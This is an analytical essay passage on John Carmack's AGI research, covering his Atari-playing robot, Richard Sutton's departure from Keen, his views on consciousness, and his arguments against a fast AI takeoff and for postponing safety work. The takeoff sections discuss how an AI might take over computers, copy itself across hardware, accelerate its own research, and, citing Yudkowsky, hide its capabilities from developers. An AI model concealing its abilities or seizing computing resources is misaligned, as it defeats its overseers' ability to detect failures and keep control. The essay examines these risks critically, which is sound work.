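### The robot that plays Atari

Keen began with the plan Carmack had described to Fridman. Carmack's 2025 slides list virtual environments, games and an "infinite video wall", and rule out language models because they "can know everything without learning anything". He lists among his missteps working at too low a level, putting off larger experiments for too long, and starting with games for the Sega Master System. He settled on Atari, then had his team build a robot to play it, which he called "kind of a stunt".

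In most reinforcement-learning research, the game waits while the program decides on a move. Carmack did the stunt because, as he wrote on a slide, "reality is not a turn based game". He reported that the programs that did best in simulation did badly once there was a delay between decision and action.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Carmack and Sutton, describes the finished machine. A camera watches a small screen, a desktop computer chooses a move, and three motors work an ordinary Atari joystick. In this version, a cheap computer emulates the console, and the program reads printed-style tags beside the picture to detect when it has scored. The whole machine costs under $1,000. The delay from picture to joystick movement is about 165 milliseconds, roughly a human reaction time, not counting the time a network needs to choose a move.

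The robot learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. Each run lasted five and a half hours, with at least four runs per game, and the 145 hours of play needed no human help. The team then transferred the trained program to a second robot of the same design, where it did worse on all six games. In Pong, it moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The team let the program keep learning on the second robot in two of the games, and it improved.

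Javed and colleagues conclude that robots need to keep adapting after training. This supports Carmack's case for lifelong learning, but only on a small scale. The program learned each game separately, and its reward was still the game's score, as it had been for Gato's teachers. Carmack knew this was unfinished, and in his slides he proposes a harder test in which one program plays eight games in turn, three times, without being told which game it is playing. He also points out that people often don't look at the score until the end.

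Building the robot confirmed much of what he had said about physical objects. Screws worked loose, plastic gears wore out, and so did the joystick until the team made the motors gentler. Carmack remained unconvinced by humanoid robots. *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, from Notes by Lex, quotes his suggestion that anyone expecting embodied AGI soon should ask a dancing robot to "learn how to play an obscure video game".

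He did change his mind about how much a simulator could leave out. In 2022 he treated the physical world mainly as a source of delay and breakage. By 2025 he was using it to find faults that simulations had hidden, and Amii, which hosted the talk, summarized his argument as saying that only contact with messy reality produces robust agents. But simulators can reproduce some of those faults, and his slides suggest adding a short queue of actions to imitate the delay. His work with the robot was therefore a modest revision of his view, because it shows that reality is a useful test but not that AGI has to develop in a body.

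### Sutton joins Keen and leaves

When Sutton joined Carmack in 2023, Amii quoted Carmack as saying that both stood "somewhat outside the mainstream", with a focus on agency and time. Sutton said they had "a common view of what is needed". His research plan was for long-lived agents that learn to predict and control what they sense in a world much more complex than they are.

Carmack and Sutton differed more on deep learning. Carmack had told Dallas Innovates that deep learning's existing tools would "almost certainly" lead to AGI. In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton, still at Keen, proposed a design in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own learned step size.

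Richard Sutton left Keen on 13 July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed, who was lead author on the robot paper. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton praised Carmack and spoke of "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, both labs believed in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience gained as the system runs, but they disagreed about deep learning, which Sutton thought "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". According to Oak Lab's website, its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, whereas Keen's robot learned partly from stored experience. Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a brain uses.

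The split was over method, and Sutton kept the aim that had brought him to Keen. The split still bears on the "six insights" because the researcher closest to Carmack's view thought the foundations needed replacing. Carmack himself may have been less sure of those foundations by then, as his 2025 slides include the question "Are neural nets and backprop even the right thing?"

### Consciousness without mystery

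At 4:30:02 Carmack told the Lex Fridman Podcast that consciousness is "kind of the way the brain feels when it's operating". He favoured "pandemonium" theories. The name comes from a 1959 paper by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who imagined a pattern-recognizing program as a crowd of demons. Some demons look for simple features of a letter, such as a bar or a curve. Others each represent a whole letter and shout louder the more of its features are found. A final demon picks the loudest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the idea in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) to argue that the brain has no central place where everything comes together for an inner observer.

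In Carmack's version, memories compete. Each association triggers others, with a little randomness, until enough of them converge and one surfaces as a conscious thought. That thought combines with what the person is looking at to form the next query to memory. He thought the randomness accounted for most of imagination and creativity. When Fridman asked whether this meant subjective experience was not essential to intelligence, Carmack said he didn't think there was "anything really important there".

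This is a plausible sketch of how one thought follows another, though Carmack cited no experiments for it. It does not explain why thinking should feel like anything. Philosophers raise that question with the zombie, a being physically identical to a person that behaves the same way but has no experience. Robert Kirk introduced the idea in 1974, and David Chalmers made it famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Chalmers argued that if zombies are possible, physical facts alone cannot explain consciousness. Carmack said he did not care about the argument "at all" once a machine was doing people's jobs. That answer is enough for an employer, but less useful to anyone who wants to know whether the machine can suffer.

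Fridman disliked seeing people treat AI systems as servants, and thought it limited what the systems could become. He argued that to be a being, an AI must make its own decisions, including the decision to leave someone who treats it badly ("I would like to break up with you now"). Carmack used "being" to mean something that never stopped learning, and he had not said that anyone owed it respect.

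Carmack agreed that cruelty to robots or to Alexa "seems to speak badly about humanity", but he saw perhaps more danger in the possibility that people, who already attribute humanity to toys, might put too much emotion into limited "proto-AIs". A few minutes earlier, Fridman had called loneliness an ocean and described such a product, an AI friend that needn't be intelligent as long as it listened and remembered. Carmack had not disputed that it would be valuable.

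His 2023 milestone seems to conflict with this view, since it required a machine that most people would recognize as conscious. Part of the conflict comes from his use of the word. In that interview he listed consciousness with associative memory, goals and planning as things AI still lacked, so he seems to have meant a way of functioning that a machine could have whether or not it felt anything. But that doesn't explain why most people would have to recognize it, when he had told Fridman "I fundamentally don't care" about those who would never believe in machine intelligence.

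## Why Carmack rejected a fast takeoff and put off safety work

Carmack thought AI might soon learn as people do, but he did not expect a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps from roughly human-level to far greater ability in days or months, too quickly for people to respond. "I do not believe in fast takeoffs," he told Fridman at 4:09:01. When Fridman asked for his reasons nearly half an hour later, Carmack talked mostly about hardware.

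### Why an AI could not take over in an instant

Carmack's case against a fast takeoff began with hardware. He did not think an AGI would need a weight for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, because computers can already do some of the brain's sensory processing with fewer. But he still expected it to need thousands of GPUs, and in 2022 it was hard to rent even a thousand at once from a cloud company. More copies of the AGI would need more data centres, which take years to build. "These aren't things that you can just magic into existence," he said. He had heard people complain about a network that someone had wired wrongly and that took a month to fix.

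Carmack called the idea that an AI could quickly take over existing computers "clearly nonsense". Computers on the internet usually connect using a set of rules called TCP, and they can open only so many connections a second, however clever the software is. He also thought the captured machines would be of little use, because engineers would design the AGI around "exactly this chip with this interconnect" (the links that carry data between chips), and it would not run on whatever else was available.

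Fridman wondered about a future in which billions of phones, and even refrigerators, had enough computing power between them. Carmack replied that raw arithmetic is usually the easy part of building a fast computer. The chips also need memory and quick links to each other, and a phone has only something like a 5G connection. An AGI running on a million phones instead of a thousand GPUs in a warehouse might work at a thousandth of the speed. An eight-hour working day would then take

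8 × 1,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 333 days

The factor of a thousand was a guess made in conversation, but the bottleneck is real, and supercomputer designers have had to deal with it from the beginning.

Carmack's picture is less reassuring about theft. He himself pointed out that the code for AGI would fit on a thumb drive, so anyone could steal it, though he said the thief would still need the right data centre and the right "life experience curriculum" to educate the program. A thief who also took the trained weights would not need the curriculum, because the weights would include the education. Even 100 trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit on five 20-terabyte hard drives.

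### What the hardware argument leaves open

These arguments make a good case against an instant takeover, which is what Carmack mainly had in mind, but a much weaker one against a takeoff lasting weeks. A limit on connections per second slows an AI's spread without stopping it. The years it takes to build a data centre matter only if the data centres don't already exist, and Carmack expected narrow AI to create "probably trillions of dollars of value", which gives companies a strong reason to build them before a takeoff begins. The arguments are almost no help against a takeoff of two or three years, because that is long enough to build more data centres.

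An AI could also stay on its own cluster, without copying itself, and write or train other programs that run on different hardware, as engineers do now. Or it could become more capable on the same chips through better methods. Carmack did not address either possibility in his answer to Fridman, which was about copying and spreading.

Carmack's own forecasts also weaken the hardware premise. He expected the cost of running AGI to fall a thousandfold, and in 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that the world was within a decade of "reasonably commonly available sufficient hardware" for AGI. He thought the brain had perhaps 500 times as many connections as GPT-3 had parameters, but called this an "extremely pessimistic" estimate of the gap, because brains are slow and sloppy and do much that doesn't matter. By his forecasts, hardware might no longer be scarce in the 2030s, when he expected AGI to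 arrive.

Better software could close the gap sooner. If a cluster runs Carmack's 128 AI workers and costs fall at his rate of a thousandfold over 20 years, the same money would pay for about 180 workers a year later. If costs fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, it would pay for about 1,660. Nobody knows whether AGI would follow that trend, but most of the gain comes from better models and doesn't have to wait for new data centers to be built.

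### How fast is fast?

Carmack never put a number on "fast". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed one in 2018. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of roughly 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes

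2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19

or 19 percent a year. People would therefore live through several astonishing years before the truly wild one, and would have some warning. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

By Christiano's measure, a takeoff can be fast and still last for years. Suppose output grows 3 percent a year for two years, then 10, 30 and 100 percent in the next three. Output rises by only about half in the four years before the year in which it doubles, so this counts as fast, yet nothing breaks Carmack's limits on networks or phones. Carmack could be right about everything he told Fridman and still be wrong about takeoff in Christiano's sense.

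Carmack made a better argument for a slow takeoff while discussing prices. If an AI worker costs $1,000 an hour at first, only a few businesses will hire one, and the effect on the economy will grow as the price falls. This is close to Christiano's picture. But the argument depends on the price falling over decades. If the price fell 13-fold each year, the whole process would take only a few years.

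Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about takeoff speed in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky's main objection was that an early version of a technology need not produce a weaker version of its later effects. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction did exist, he wrote, but only an hour before one that could. Similarly, a program with 19 of the 20 critical insights will not necessarily have 95 percent of the finished program's ability.

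This is awkward for Carmack because he thought fewer than six insights were missing. If the other insights do little without the last one, AI's ability could jump when somebody finds it, and the GPUs would already be running. Carmack expected toddler-level AI to come first and serve as a warning. That may happen, but he had no evidence about how long that stage would last, and he expected an army of engineers to get through it as quickly as they could.

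Carmack and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions from the similarity between animal and human brains. Carmack thought that brains developed along a "smooth spectrum", with culture and speech exaggerating the gap between animals and people, so he expected gradual progress. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. If the difference in brains is that small, a small improvement to a program might also have enormous effects. Carmack's point about culture makes this more likely, if anything, because an AI can start with a copy of much of the culture that people took thousands of years to build.

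Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it left easy improvements unused. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales shoot up overnight, but only because the company had neglected sales until then. AI companies are already looking for ways to improve their systems, so Christiano expects them to pick up improvements one at a time.

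That reply works well for language models, which many rich companies are racing to improve. It fits Carmack's own project badly, because his hopes for Keen depended on the sort of neglect that Christiano thinks produces sudden jumps. Carmack was looking for powerful ideas that the industry had forgotten, and if he found one, the industry would already have huge amounts of hardware to run it.

### AI that does AI research

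Yudkowsky's other main reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AI will improve AI, a possibility Carmack did not discuss when Fridman asked about takeoff. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at this work before it is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the gap might be only a month or even an hour.

A simple formula shows why the two can look at the same progress and expect different things. Suppose AI does a share p of research work in no time at all, and everything else takes as long as before. Research then becomes faster by a factor of

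1 / (1 − p)

When AI's share is 50 percent, the speed is twice the original. At 90 percent it is ten times the original, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Steady growth in AI's share can therefore look unremarkable for years, with most of the speedup coming near the end.

The formula also gives Carmack a stronger hardware argument than the ones he used. Researchers have to test their ideas, and big tests tie up many GPUs for a long time. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of the work, better thinking alone can't make research more than five times faster. Even *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* grants, when discussing Yudkowsky's example of minds that think a million times faster than people, that other inputs would "dominate" at such speeds. But better researchers might learn the same thing from fewer or smaller experiments, so the time spent waiting could shrink too. Limited computing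 power would slow a takeoff driven by software, but it is hard to say by how much.

Carmack thought AGI still needed new ideas, so the share of those that AI can contribute matters more to his argument than the share of the engineering it can do. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two research questions but produced nothing that the original researchers would accept. If AI is still that much weaker at the rest of research, a takeoff within weeks looks unlikely for now. But two rejected results are weak evidence, and there is little reason for reassurance about the next few years, because the length of task that models can complete is doubling every few months by METR's measure.

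### Why he would wait to work on safety

Carmack concluded that safety work could wait because he did not expect a fast takeoff. Fridman had just suggested that AI might manipulate people who became attached to it. Carmack answered, at 4:34:41, that he stayed away from discussions of AI ethics and that safety was similar: "I think it's just premature." He said that some people enjoy thinking about impractical things, and that there would be time for the debates "when we know the shape of what we're debating", which would be once the toddler-like learner existed. Until then, he would not put his money into safety work.

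Some people think society should start on safety early because AI will move too fast and society is slow to reach agreement or even to come up with ideas. "Maybe that's true," Carmack said. He also thought the people who worried about AI were sincere. As far as he could tell, Elon Musk was "completely serious" about AGI as a threat to human existence. Carmack had tried to get Musk to talk about it, but Musk didn't want to, and Carmack sensed some fatalism. He found this odd because Musk's own company, Tesla, might be among the leaders on the way to AGI.

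There is a sensible idea behind waiting, which is that people who prepare for the wrong machine waste their effort. If Carmack had succeeded in raising a brain-like learner in a virtual world, much of the safety research on other designs might have become irrelevant, and researchers would have had to ask how to bring up such a learner safely. (One reader online credited him with a five-year goal for this, but the date he gave Fridman for signs of life was 2030.)

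But this argument is about which safety work to do, and Carmack used it to put off nearly all safety work. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* makes a more useful distinction. If takeoff is fast, researchers must have the technical answers ready beforehand. If it is slow, they can test weaker systems as they go, and should put more of their effort into being able to steer governments and companies. That ability also takes years to build. Someone who agrees with Carmack about takeoff therefore has reason to start the political work early, and the slowness he conceded strengthens that reason.

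The case for waiting also depends on people using the warning well. Yudkowsky doubted they would, citing Covid. He complained that although the pandemic arrived in fairly predictable waves, regulators kept to their leisurely pace and nobody scrambled to build more vaccine factories. One can dispute his account of the pandemic, but Carmack gave no reason to think governments would do better with AI.

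Carmack's timetable also leaves little room for delay. He wanted the debate to begin at the toddler stage, after which he thought the rest was "a done deal". In 2023 he pictured remote AI workers being available for hire around 2033. If signs of life came in 2030, people would have about three years to settle the rules, while engineers and investors would have strong reasons to continue.

His confidence probably comes partly from engineering, where people usually build something, watch it fail and fix it. Carmack had done this with rockets for 13 years. The method works when failures are visible and people survive them. It may work less well for a general learner, because engineers have so far made only narrow systems safe, and nobody has had to give a general one exactly the goals they intended. Yudkowsky also argues that a sufficiently capable AI might hide what it can do, in which case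 its developers would miss some failures.

A person can also doubt a fast takeoff and still want action now. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport argues that pursuing superintelligence leads laboratories into reckless experiments, so he wants outside intervention. He has stronger doubts about takeoff than Carmack, who treated such doubts as grounds for leaving safety alone.

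### Whether the time has come

AI probably hasn't met Carmack's test, taken literally. It still lacks the lasting, childlike learning he described, and according to Amii's summary, his 2025 talk was about fundamental problems that remained unsolved. Someone who applied the test strictly could still call safety work premature in December 2026.

Carmack wanted to wait until people knew the shape of what they were debating. They now know a good deal about it, because the systems exist, companies sell them, and anyone can study what they do. His reason for the test therefore supports starting safety work before the test is met. He foresaw something like these systems in his "doom version" of AGI, but he did not consider that such a system might need safety work before anything like a toddler appeared.

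*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Amodei called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing the technology. His warning is much closer to the fast takeoff Carmack dismissed than to anything Carmack said about toddlers, although Carmack's point about TCP rules out an instant takeover, not a danger that develops over months. Franzen worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which could happen without a takeoff.

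Carmack's later public remarks have mostly been about the benefits of AI. In April 2025 he defended AI tools in a post that Willison reproduces. He said it was an open question whether the work would follow the path of farming, where machines let a tiny fraction of the old workforce feed everyone, or social media, where many people found new ways to make a living. Either way, he wrote, "don't use power tools because they take people's jobs" was not a winning strategy. This is a reasonable view of competition between workers, but it doesn't address whether people can control the tools.

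Carmack gave his fullest answer in 2023, when Dallas Innovates asked what was wrong with people doing human tasks. He compared AGI to immigration and population growth. The world is far better with 8 billion people than it was with 50 million living in caves, he said, and he was confident that progress would "accelerate extraordinarily" once people welcomed "artificial beings into our community". The published interview contains nothing about safety. The comparison also leaves out that a customer could start as many copies of his remote workers as the hardware allowed and have them all at work the same day, which is what would make them so valuable.
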